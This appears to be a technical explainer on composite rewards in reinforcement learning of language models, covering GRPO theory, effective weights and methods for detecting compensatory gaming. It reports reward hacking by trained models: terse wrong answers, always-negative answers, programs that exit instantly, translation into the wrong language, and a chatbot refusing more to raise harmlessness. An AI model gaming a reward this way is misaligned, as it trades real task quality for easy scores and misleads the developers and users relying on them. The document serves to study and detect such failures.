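# Detecting when a model trades one reward for another by evaluating each reward component separately

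## Rewards with several parts, and how a rising total can hide a loss

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its responses to prompts. Each response gets a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. They usually want responses to have more than one quality, such as being both correct and short, or both helpful and harmless, so they often add several scores together to get the reward.

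Because the parts are added together, the total can rise when the model gains on an easy part but gets worse on a part that matters more. Someone who watches only the total will not notice the loss. This trade is called compensatory gaming when the designers did not want it. The obvious way to catch it is to evaluate each part separately, which practitioners do in several ways, some more reliable than others.

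### Where the scores come from

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts training a language model with classic reinforcement learning, in which a thermostat, for example, acts repeatedly in a room whose temperature keeps changing. A chatbot in training typically gets one prompt, writes one response and receives one numerical reward for the whole response.

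That number may come from a learned reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. The standard version gives each response a score r and puts the probability that a person prefers response i to response j at σ(r_i − r_j), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A score of 2.3 therefore means little by itself. If a developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, their scores have no common zero, and there is no particular reason for a point on one to be worth a point on the other.

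When a task has a checkable answer, a simple rule can replace the reward model. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs code against its tests. Developers tend to add smaller rewards to this check. Among models that reason at length before answering, Lambert lists DeepSeek R1 and Magistral as having extra rewards for formatting the reasoning correctly and for not switching languages partway through, and INTELLECT-2 as having a small penalty for length.

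Most requests have no answer key, so developers increasingly use rubrics to score responses to them. A rubric is a checklist, usually written for one prompt, that an AI judge applies to each response. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some of the rubric's ten items are nearly mechanical (are there exactly five artifacts?) and others call for taste (does the response avoid needless detail?). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compute the reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the response should have and negative for something it should avoid, and the judge answers yes or no. A response earns the absolute value of a criterion's weight if it has the good property or lacks the bad one. The total is divided by the sum of the absolute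 values of all the weights, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. The AI model that judges responses during training is called the training judge.

### From many scores to one

Call the separate scores component rewards, R_1 to R_K, and the single number that the developer makes from them the composite reward. It is usually a weighted sum:

R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + … + w_K R_K = Σ w_k R_k

The components are rarely equally important. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) distinguish a primary reward, such as correctness, from auxiliary rewards, such as brevity or efficiency. The primary reward is the one the designers care about most, and it is often the hardest to earn. Auxiliary rewards shape how the model does the task.

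A composite reward can itself be part of another composite. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward for research agents, which are models that gather evidence and write reports. An AI judge marks each rubric item from 0 to 4, and an average weighted by importance combines the marks into one rubric reward. This is then added to rewards for format, citation quality and tool use, with the largest weight on the rubric reward because it provides the main signal about content. Gains on other rubric items can hide a loss on one item in the average, and gains in the other rewards can hide it in the sum.

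Much recent work trains on the composite reward using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, for instance eight, and each response i gets a composite reward r_i. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from r_i and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The result is the response's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std. Training makes responses with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the group's mean, more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older method, needs an extra copy of the model to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean. If all eight responses earn the same total, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

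This calculation uses only the sum of the components. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. A correct but badly formatted answer scores [1, 0, 0], and a well-formatted wrong answer scores [0, 1, 0]. Both total 1, so the algorithm treats them alike. Dividing by the spread removes more information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 whether the other earns one or both.

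The weights also don't fully determine how much each component influences training, because the components' ranges and spreads matter too. In a tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues use, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so a plain sum gives correctness six times the range of format. *AeSlides* (2026), a paper on generating presentation slides, reports that in a simulation with four components and groups of eight responses, a component dominated the update once its standard deviation was roughly three times that of the others.

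Rubrics can also create a subtler imbalance, because a judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the gap between the average score a judge gives to responses that satisfy a criterion and the average it gives to those that do not. A criterion's actual effect on the expected reward is its weight times this gap. With Mistral-7B as judge, the gap averaged about 22 on the judge's raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Equalizing the gaps, even with the true labels available, lowered the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. So equal weights do not necessarily give the components equal influence, and there may be no quick way to correct this.

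### The accounting identity

Whatever the weights do to the learning, they make the bookkeeping easy. Take two checkpoints, that is, saved copies of the policy from different points in training, and score both on the same prompts with the same weights. Then

change in R = Σ w_k × (change in R_k)

This is exact. Every movement of the composite splits without remainder into contributions from the components.

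For example, a developer might train a chatbot on helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted 0.5.

| Component | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 | −0.060 |
| Harmlessness | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Composite | 0.650 | 0.715 | | +0.065 |

The composite reward rose by 0.065, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 0.12, a fifth of its earlier value. A model that simply refuses more requests could produce numbers like these, since refusing is an easy way to be harmless. Whether the total rises also depends on the weights. The harmlessness score rose by 0.25, about 2.1 times the drop in helpfulness, so the total would have fallen between the same two checkpoints if the developer had weighted helpfulness more than about 2.1 times as heavily as harmlessness.

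The subtraction also works on real training data. In a mathematics run with equal weights, Yuan and colleagues saw the total reward rise from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Accuracy therefore contributed −0.168 to the rise of 0.528, so format and length together must have added 0.696. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted answers, which earned the format and length rewards even when they were wrong.

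An uneven split can be harmless, though. *SAW* (2026) plots each reward separately for a tool-use run, also under GRPO with equal weights. The correctness reward levelled off early, while the format reward kept changing. Late in a run like that, the total mostly tracks format and is no longer a good measure of performance on the main task, but correctness has not necessarily got worse.

If the weights change during training, as in the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, the identity gains a second term, Σ (change in w_k) × (new R_k), and the total can rise without any component changing. Some developers grant an easy reward only when a harder one clears a threshold, in which case the sum must use the granted reward instead of the raw score. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the logged total includes that penalty, the sum must include it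 as another component. Because the identity is only arithmetic, it can locate the loss in helpfulness but can't establish that the harmlessness reward caused it, since helpfulness might have fallen anyway.

### Four ways for a total to rise

In the best case, the total rises because every component improves, and the chatbot becomes both more helpful and less harmful.

Another is an accepted trade-off, in which one component falls but the designers knew it might and would make the same choice again. For example, a company that pays for every word its model writes may gladly give up a point of accuracy for answers half as long.

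Compensatory gaming can look the same on a chart. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One example question asks for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. With correctness as the only reward, the model works through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answers 4. With the two rewards summed, it writes only eight tokens and incorrectly answers 1. Both rewards were sensible and neither had a bug, so Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking, their name for the broader failure, as a property of the combined reward rather than any single component.

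Component scores alone can't show whether a model is gaming its reward or making an acceptable trade-off, because that depends on how much the designers value each component. Li and colleagues make this precise in a simplified model. One kind of response always earns the auxiliary reward, and the other earns the primary reward with probability ρ. (Both kinds also have the same chance of earning the two rewards together, which cancels out of the comparison.) A composite that weights the two rewards equally favours the first kind. This counts as hacking exactly when ρ w_P > w_A, where w_P and w_A are the designers' true weights on the primary and auxiliary rewards. For example, suppose the primary reward is for correctness, the auxiliary reward is for brevity, and the second kind of response succeeds half the time. The composite then steers the model wrong if the designers value correctness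 three times as much as brevity, but the trade-off is acceptable if they value it one and a half times as much.

The last and most awkward possibility is that every component score rises while the responses get worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because learned reward models, AI judges and rule-based checks are all stand-ins for what developers want, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the stand-ins miss. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the model may also score well on new examples, because the measure used to score them was never quite right.

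Mahmoud and colleagues report something close to a real instance. After they trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong training judge, they asked a panel of three leading AI models to compare it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics mostly rewarded including content and rarely penalised errors. The panel's judgments are only evidence, since it too consists of AI models. The example is also imperfect, because satisfaction of the few rubric items that penalise errors or unwanted content fell by two percentage points over training. But a developer who plotted the overall rubric score, even next to a format score, would have seen no reason to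 worry.

Separate scores can distinguish a total that rose because every component improved from one that rose because some components improved while others fell, which the total alone cannot do. On their own, they cannot distinguish true improvement from scores that no longer track quality, because the scores rise in both cases. They also cannot distinguish an accepted trade-off from compensatory gaming unless someone has stated a priority among the components. This can be a simple ranking or a floor, such as "helpfulness may not drop by more than 0.02". The stated priority is far more convincing if the developers wrote it down before the run, since almost any exchange can look acceptable to people who already have the finished model.

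Developers can obtain or check the separate scores in several ways. They can plot each component through a training run and compare the curves with a primary-only run, which uses the same model, data and budget but rewards only the primary component. People can rate responses on one quality at a time. A reference judge, an AI judge that is stronger than the training judge or independent of it, can assess a gain on each criterion separately. It can also score held-out axes, which are qualities measured but left out of the reward. Counting refusals and words is a cruder method that takes very little effort.

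## Theory: why the easier component tends to win

Evaluating each reward component separately can show which one got worse after training, but not why that one was likely to. Several recent analyses find that training on a summed reward favours components that are easy to earn and components whose scores vary widely among the responses to a prompt. A primary component such as correctness on hard problems can be at a disadvantage because it is hard to earn and its scores vary little among responses.

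### A model with two rewards

The simplified model that Li and colleagues use to separate hacking from an acceptable trade-off also predicts where training ends up. It has one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the primary reward R_P is for correctness and the auxiliary reward R_A is for brevity. The policy can choose solving, which means working through the problem and favours the primary reward, or guessing, which is quick and favours the auxiliary reward. It can also choose a third action that earns nothing.

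Two probabilities determine what solving and guessing earn. The compatibility η (eta) is the chance of earning both rewards at once, and the primary success rate ρ (rho) is the chance that solving earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

| Outcome | Chance when solving | Chance when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Primary reward only | (1 − η)ρ | 0 |
| Auxiliary reward only | 0 | 1 − η |
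| Neither | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 |

A function f turns the two rewards into the composite reward. Li and colleagues assume that f is symmetric, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1) and a response with one success gets the same total whichever reward it earned. A plain sum or average works this way. The expected composite rewards are then

guessing: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(0,1)

solving: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) [ρ f(1,0) + (1 − ρ) f(0,0)]

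The first terms cancel when we subtract the second line from the first. Replacing f(0,1) with f(1,0), which symmetry allows, leaves

gap = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

The gap is positive as long as η and ρ are below 1 and one success earns more reward than none. So guessing has the higher expected total unless the model solves perfectly.

Theorem 1 establishes where training ends up, which doesn't follow from a higher expected total alone. It assumes that f is symmetric, that earning another reward never lowers the total, and that one success gives a higher total than none. It also assumes that η and ρ are below 1 and that each group has at least two responses. Under these assumptions, repeatedly applying the average GRPO update drives the probability of guessing to 1. This holds for any positive step size and any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even one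 that nearly always solves. The proof also covers Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. It doesn't cover a composite equal to the smaller of the two rewards, because a single success then earns nothing.

For example, let η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and let f be the average of the two rewards. Solving is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and brief with probability 0.1. Guessing is always brief and is correct with probability 0.1.

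| | Solving | Guessing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| Brevity | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Average (the composite) | 0.505 | 0.55 | +0.045 |

A policy that switches from solving to guessing gains 0.045 in total reward, which matches the formula (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5), but loses nearly all of its correctness. If the designers' true weights are 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the value of its responses to the designers falls from 0.83 to 0.19.

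### The shape of the curves

The theorem allows correctness to rise before it falls. Li and colleagues computed the average updates for this example with groups of eight, starting from a policy that picks the useless action 50% of the time, solving 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Solving became more common at first, and guessing took over later.

In the simplest form of the update, training changes the policy's preference for an action in proportion to the action's current probability multiplied by the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the policy's average. At the start, the average is about 0.25, and guessing is 0.30 above it while solving is 0.25 above it. But the policy solves nine times as often as it guesses, so the preference for solving increases more than seven times as much. Suppose that the useless action later disappears and the policy solves 90% of the time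 and guesses 10%. The average is then 0.5095. Solving is now slightly below average and guessing is above it, so every update from here on moves probability towards guessing.

Correctness should therefore rise and then collapse. Once the useless action is gone, the total must lie between 0.505 and 0.55 whatever the mix of solving and guessing. The total therefore rises quickly from 0.25 to a little over 0.5, then by less than 0.05 more while correctness falls from around 0.9 to 0.1. On a chart of the total alone, the collapse would look like an ordinary plateau, but the brevity curve would show it clearly, rising from about 0.1 to 1.

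How long this takes depends on the size of the gap. In the example, guessing reached 99% after 10,235 updates. With η raised to 0.2, it took 16,543, and with η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a less favourable start, it took about a million. These counts don't translate into steps of a real training run. But the theorem describes a limit, and developers may stop training long before reaching it, so good correctness at the end of a short run is weak evidence about a longer one.

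A real training run by Liu and colleagues only partly fits the two-reward model. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, with equal weights on correctness and on staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, although under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 of the 500 steps. The easier reward did come first, but the model was still earning the harder one at the end. One likely reason is that many correct solutions fit within 4,000 tokens, so the two rewards are fairly compatible. Another is that a language model can learn to write shorter correct solutions, whereas solving never improves in the two-reward model.

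### Spread and effective weights

A formula explains why a component with widely spread scores can dominate the update. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by its correlation with the GRPO advantage. If the correlation is near 1, training mostly rewards that component, and if it is near 0, training mostly ignores it. For a large group of responses they derive

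Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of component i across the responses to the prompt, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X_i is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. If the components are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i / σ.

If two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a case that Ichihara and colleagues also simulate, their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.1. The components' correlations with the total are then about 0.20 and 0.98. A response that is one standard deviation above average on the first component and one below on the second has a total of 1 − 5 = −4 relative to the average, which gives it an advantage of −4/5.1 ≈ −0.78. Training discourages this response, even though its gain on one component equals its loss on the other when both are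 measured in standard deviations.

A weight changes a component's influence only by changing its spread. Multiplying a component by w_i also multiplies its standard deviation σ_i by w_i, so its influence depends on w_i σ_i, its effective weight. With stated weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the effective weights in the example are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second component has more influence despite having a quarter of the stated weight. For the first component to count four times as much as the second, the stated weights would need to be in a ratio of 20 to 1.

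If the components are negatively correlated, training can discourage one of them even though its weight is positive. For example, if the same two components again have equal weights and their correlation is −0.4, their covariance is −2 and the total's standard deviation is about 4.7. The first component's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 2) / 4.7 ≈ −0.21, so on average training discourages responses that do well on that component. With two equally weighted components, this happens whenever their correlation is below −σ_1/σ_2, which is −0.2 here.

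Difficulty also affects spread. A reward of 0 or 1 that responses earn with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If 5% of responses are correct and 50% are brief, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.5, so with equal stated weights brevity has about 2.3 times the effective weight. Because the standard deviations change as the model learns, the effective weights can change severalfold during a run even if the stated weights stay fixed. When 99% of responses are brief, for example, the standard deviation of brevity is only 0.1.

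The imbalance is already present in the summed reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, GRPO divides every component in a group by the same number, so the division leaves the components' relative influence unchanged. It does, however, let the component with the largest variance set the size of the whole update. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total's variance and therefore nearly determines the divisor.

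Developers could monitor this directly. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compute the share of variance that comes from each of several dimensions of quality, and treat a growing departure from the initial shares as a sign that the policy is exploiting one dimension. Their dimensions come from a learned preference model, and the idea carries over imperfectly to yes-or-no rewards. In the solving-and-guessing example, every response is brief once the takeover is complete, so brevity has no variance and correctness accounts for all the variance. A developer would have to detect the change before the takeover was complete.

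A machine translation experiment also provides evidence for the variance argument. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a learned accuracy score and a readability score that varied more. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese. When they standardized each reward separately before adding them, which makes the spreads equal, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy rose slightly to 0.66.

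Another of their experiments suggests that spread is only part of the explanation. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before GRPO training to 68.7% after it. A penalty for non-Chinese text cut this to 1.2%, and accuracy ended slightly above its starting value, even though the readability reward still varied more than the accuracy score. The wide spread seems to have been harmful mainly because the readability reward had a loophole.

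Ease and spread are separate problems, so giving the rewards equal spreads doesn't remove the advantage of the easier one. Li and colleagues standardized each reward separately in their two-reward model, a case Theorem 1 doesn't cover. In the example with η = 0.1, guessing still took over, after 7,186 updates compared with 10,235 under ordinary GRPO. With η = 0.2, the policy kept solving when it started from the same point but ended up guessing when it started from another.

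### Why a small weight may not help

One precaution is to give the auxiliary reward a low weight w while keeping the primary weight at 1. In the two-reward model, training without the division by the standard deviation ends in solving whenever w is below ρ. So a weight of 0.1 is enough for any prompt on which solving works more than 10% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes this on hard prompts. Suppose a group of eight responses has no correct responses and two brief ones, and w = 0.1. The two brief responses get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. Each brief response gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.043 ≈ 1.73. If the developer cuts w to 0.001, the rewards, mean and standard deviation all shrink a hundredfold, so the advantage is still 1.73. In general, when K of n responses earn the auxiliary reward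 and none earns the primary one, the advantage is √((n − K)/K), which does not depend on w.

The outcome changes if one of the other six responses is correct. With w still at 0.1, the correct response gets +2.62 and the two brief ones get −0.15 each. The low weight works as intended here because the brevity reward is small relative to the reward for correctness. How often a group has no correct response depends on the prompt. If each response has a 20% chance of being correct, all eight fail about 17% of the time, and this rises to about 66% if the chance is 5%.

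The division doesn't change the balance between components within a group, but it inflates the groups in which only the auxiliary reward varies. Li and colleagues searched for the largest auxiliary weight at which the model still learns to solve the task when no response can earn both rewards (η = 0).

| ρ | Without the division | GRPO, policy starts with 85% solving | GRPO, policy starts with 60% guessing |
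|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 means every weight below the primary reward's was safe, and a 0 means guessing won at every weight tested, down to 0.001. On easy prompts, GRPO tolerates larger auxiliary weights than training without the division does. On hard prompts it tolerates only much smaller ones, and at ρ = 0.2 or below guessing won at every weight from both starting points. In this model, therefore, no single weight is safe for every prompt in a training set that includes some very hard ones. Li and colleagues also trained language models with reduced auxiliary weights, and in one setting every weight they tried only delayed the collapse.

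Liu and colleagues found that modest changes in a reward's weight can have very little effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a correctness weight of 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With GRPO, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by less than half a percentage point. The model clearly began to exceed the limit more often only when the length weight reached 0.25.

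*GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct response can receive a negative advantage under a composite reward if its total is below the group's mean. Suppose correctness, format and length are each worth 1 point. Seven responses are wrong but short and well formatted, and one is correct but long and messy. The seven earn 2 points each and the correct one earns 1, so its advantage is −2.65 and training discourages the only correct answer in the group.

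In the opposite case, where every response is correct, the primary reward is constant and the auxiliary one alone ranks the responses. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) work this out in *CONCUR* for training that standardizes each component separately. If seven of eight correct responses have the same length score and the eighth has a lower one, the eighth gets a combined score of −2.47, whether the difference is 0.5 or 0.01. A wrong answer gets −1.87 in a group where half the answers are correct and all the correct ones have full length scores. A correct response can therefore be penalized more for a trivial difference in length than another response is for being wrong.

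This was fairly common in practice. Near the end of one of their runs, every response was correct in 16% of the math groups used for training. That run already withheld the length reward from wrong answers, so doing this doesn't prevent the problem. Setting the weights of all such conditional auxiliary rewards to zero raised the math score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3 points, so auxiliary rewards don't always work against the main task.

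### What the theory leaves out

The two-reward model uses rewards of 0 or 1. Many real components are graded, such as a judge's mark from 0 to 4, so a model can earn some reward for partial progress on the hard component. That might keep the model attempting the hard component when an all-or-nothing reward would not.

The policy is also only a table of three probabilities for one prompt, with η and ρ fixed. Language models use the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of guessing learned on hard problems may spread to easy ones, or skill at easy problems may help with hard ones. More importantly, training is usually meant to raise ρ. Because ρ is fixed in this model, the policy can learn to choose solving more often but can't get better at it, so the model's predictions are probably too pessimistic for runs in which the primary skill improves quickly.

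Theorem 1 follows the average update, whereas real training draws a small random group each time. Li and colleagues checked this with simulated random groups, but only in the special case where solving always succeeds and no response earns both rewards. When guessing began ahead of solving, all 300 GRPO simulations ended as the averaged calculation predicted. When the two began level, the outcome depended on chance, and guessing won about half the time. The analysis also omits the limit on the size of each update and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which are common in training. A strong enough penalty could keep a policy far from the extreme that the theorem describes. The formula of Ichihara and colleagues is narrower still, since it assumes an unlimited number of responses per prompt and describes only the direction of a single update, not where training ends.

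Finally, the theory assumes we know which reward is primary. This is easy to identify when one component is correctness, but much harder with a rubric of twenty criteria, where easy and hard items may carry the same weight.

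## Controlled training runs: plotting each component separately

In the two-reward model, the total looks flat while correctness falls sharply, and plotting each reward separately shows the trade immediately. Real runs are harder to interpret because a component's score can also change when the prompts change, when responses hit a length limit, or by chance. Developers therefore need fixed test prompts and a comparison run as well as separate curves.

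Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, recommend evaluating a policy by a separate total for each reward component instead of a single total. Their advice is for robots and other control systems, whose rewards often balance goals such as reaching a target quickly and saving energy. To illustrate, they trained simulated robots on a reward of (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of safety constraints satisfied. As α rose, the robots soon began to respect the constraints, but too high a value quickly hurt task performance. By 2023, the Eureka system was using component curves to revise reward functions.

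### Logging and attribution

The first step is to record each component's unweighted mean and standard deviation at every training step, so that the scores remain comparable if the weights later change. The standard deviation is most useful when computed within each group of responses to the same prompt and then averaged over groups, because GRPO only compares responses within a group. Multiplying this average by the component's weight gives its effective weight.

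Standard logs may not show each reward component separately. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) lists metrics that TRL, an open-source training library, records for GRPO, including the average reward after weighting, the standard deviation of the reward, the mean response length and the share of responses that hit the length limit. The average after weighting is the composite reward, so it can't reveal a trade between components. Metric names also differ between trainers. A short trial run is an easy way to check that every component has its own curve in the log.

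Training curves also use different prompts at each training step, so a dip in correctness may only mean that a batch was hard. The second step is therefore to save checkpoints and score them all on one fixed set of held-out prompts, with the same sampling settings and length limit.

The next step is to subtract the scores of a fixed checkpoint, normally the model before reinforcement learning, from those of each later checkpoint. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one would split a slow decline into many small changes, each easy to dismiss as noise. It also helps to make a second comparison, with the checkpoint that has the best primary score so far, because this catches a component that rose and then fell but is still above its starting value.

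The accounting identity then gives each component's share of the gain:

share of component k = w_k × (change in R_k) / (change in R)

In the earlier chatbot example, the shares are −92% for helpfulness and 192% for harmlessness. When the total rises, a negative share indicates that the model traded that component for another. Shares become erratic when the total barely changes, as on the plateau in the two-reward model, so developers should report the contributions too.

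Each contribution needs a confidence interval, which a bootstrap over prompts can provide. The bootstrap draws as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and recomputes the contributions. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Each drawn prompt must keep its responses from both checkpoints. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between prompts will widen the interval unnecessarily.

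*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) shows why intervals matter. The experiment compared a learned reward with scores from AI judges, not separate components, but the same statistics apply. Each comparison was between responses to the same prompt at adjacent checkpoints. In the most aggressive training setting, the learned reward rose while the main judge's score fell in 14.5% of comparisons. Subtracting a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty lowered this to 11.3%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 9.0 percentage points to a rise of 2.7.

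Averages can also hide losses on particular prompts. In 3 of 12 settings, Abahana found such divergence on individual prompts but not between checkpoint averages. Some of those cases are probably noise, since the method counted even the smallest fall in a judge's 1–10 score. A reasonable compromise is to compute the contributions separately for easy, medium and hard prompts, because the theory suggests that hard prompts are the most vulnerable.

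The last step is to compare the composite run with a run trained on the primary reward alone. Training on a composite usually affects correctness in several ways at once, and a comparison with the untrained model can't separate these effects. The difference in correctness between the two runs at the same step estimates the effect of the auxiliary reward. The runs can also differ by chance, which a bootstrap over prompts does not capture, so it is better to repeat both with different random seeds if the budget allows.

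### Eight comparisons with a primary-only run

Li and colleagues made this comparison for the models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard math problems and programming tasks. Every run lasted 500 steps. The primary reward was for a correct final answer or a program that passed all its tests.

Each training run paired the main reward with one of four auxiliary rewards. Two rewarded qualities a developer might want, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for programs that run in under 60 milliseconds. The other two imitated a flawed grader, one by rewarding any negative final answer and one by rewarding any program that finishes within 3 milliseconds. Only about 5% of the math problems have a negative answer, and no correct program ran within 3 milliseconds.

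The table gives pass@4 on held-out problems, which is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Untrained | Primary-only | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
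| Program under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| Program under 60 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Program under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Program under 3 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

The summed reward did far worse than the primary-only run in every row, as expected from Theorem 1. The models' outputs show why. With the brevity reward, both models ended up writing nine tokens on average, just enough for a bare answer in the required format. With the negative-answer reward, nearly every answer was negative. With the 3-millisecond reward, over 90% of the programs exited almost immediately.

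In the math runs, the auxiliary curve, which shows the share of short or negative answers on held-out problems, climbed towards 100%, and correctness then fell. When Li and colleagues trained on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the model learned the brevity shortcut first and then the negative-answer shortcut. Both models ended with under 2% of their attempts correct.

An early rise in the auxiliary curve is a useful warning, but it does not prove that anything is wrong. In another run, Li and colleagues gave the 4B model the brevity reward only when its answer was correct. The share of short answers still rose from 1% to 71%, yet pass@4 reached 0.581, not far below the primary-only run. The brevity curve climbs steeply in both this healthy run and the collapsed one, but the two differ in correctness when compared with the primary-only run at the same step.

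Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. One of the other methods that Li and colleagues tested is mathematically equivalent to the equal-weight sum, so its runs are in effect repeats of the equal-weight runs. In all four math settings, the share of correct attempts differed by at most 0.007 between the two methods. However, all of these runs collapsed, and runs that did not collapse might vary more.

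### Why the untrained model can be a misleading baseline

In seven of the eight rows, the model trained on the summed reward scored level with the untrained model or below it, so a developer would have noticed a problem without a primary-only run. The exception is the 4B model with the brevity reward, whose pass@4 rose from 0.076 to 0.220. A developer could have mistaken this for good progress without the primary-only run, which reached 0.634.

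Splitting the total into components doesn't help if the baseline is the untrained model. The components in this table are the share of single attempts that are correct and the share that are under 200 tokens, and the composite is their average.

| | Correctness | Brevity | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Primary-only run | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.351 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.604 |
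| Contribution to the gain over the untrained model | +0.079 | +0.495 | +0.574 |
| Contribution to the gap from the primary-only run | −0.148 | +0.401 | +0.253 |

Both components improved compared with the untrained model, and correctness accounts for 14% of the gain, so this comparison shows no sign of a trade. Compared with the primary-only run, however, correctness makes a large negative contribution.

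The untrained score is also probably too low. Li and colleagues stopped every answer in these runs at 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model's answers averaged 497. Most of them must have hit the limit or come close, and many probably stopped before reaching a final answer. The paper doesn't report how many of this model's answers were cut off, but it does for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same kind of problem. Raising the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens reduced the untrained 30B model's incomplete answers from 92% to 13% and increased its correct answers from 5% to 68%. A higher limit wouldn't have helped the 4B model trained on the summed reward, because its answers were only nine tokens long. The untrained 4B model might well have beaten it under a higher limit, in which case the apparent tripling of the score would have been a drop.

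The limit also affects the primary-only run. If long answers can't finish, the correctness reward itself favours shorter ones. The 4B model's answers shrank from 497 to 310 tokens under the correctness reward alone, so part of its improvement probably came from learning to finish within the limit.

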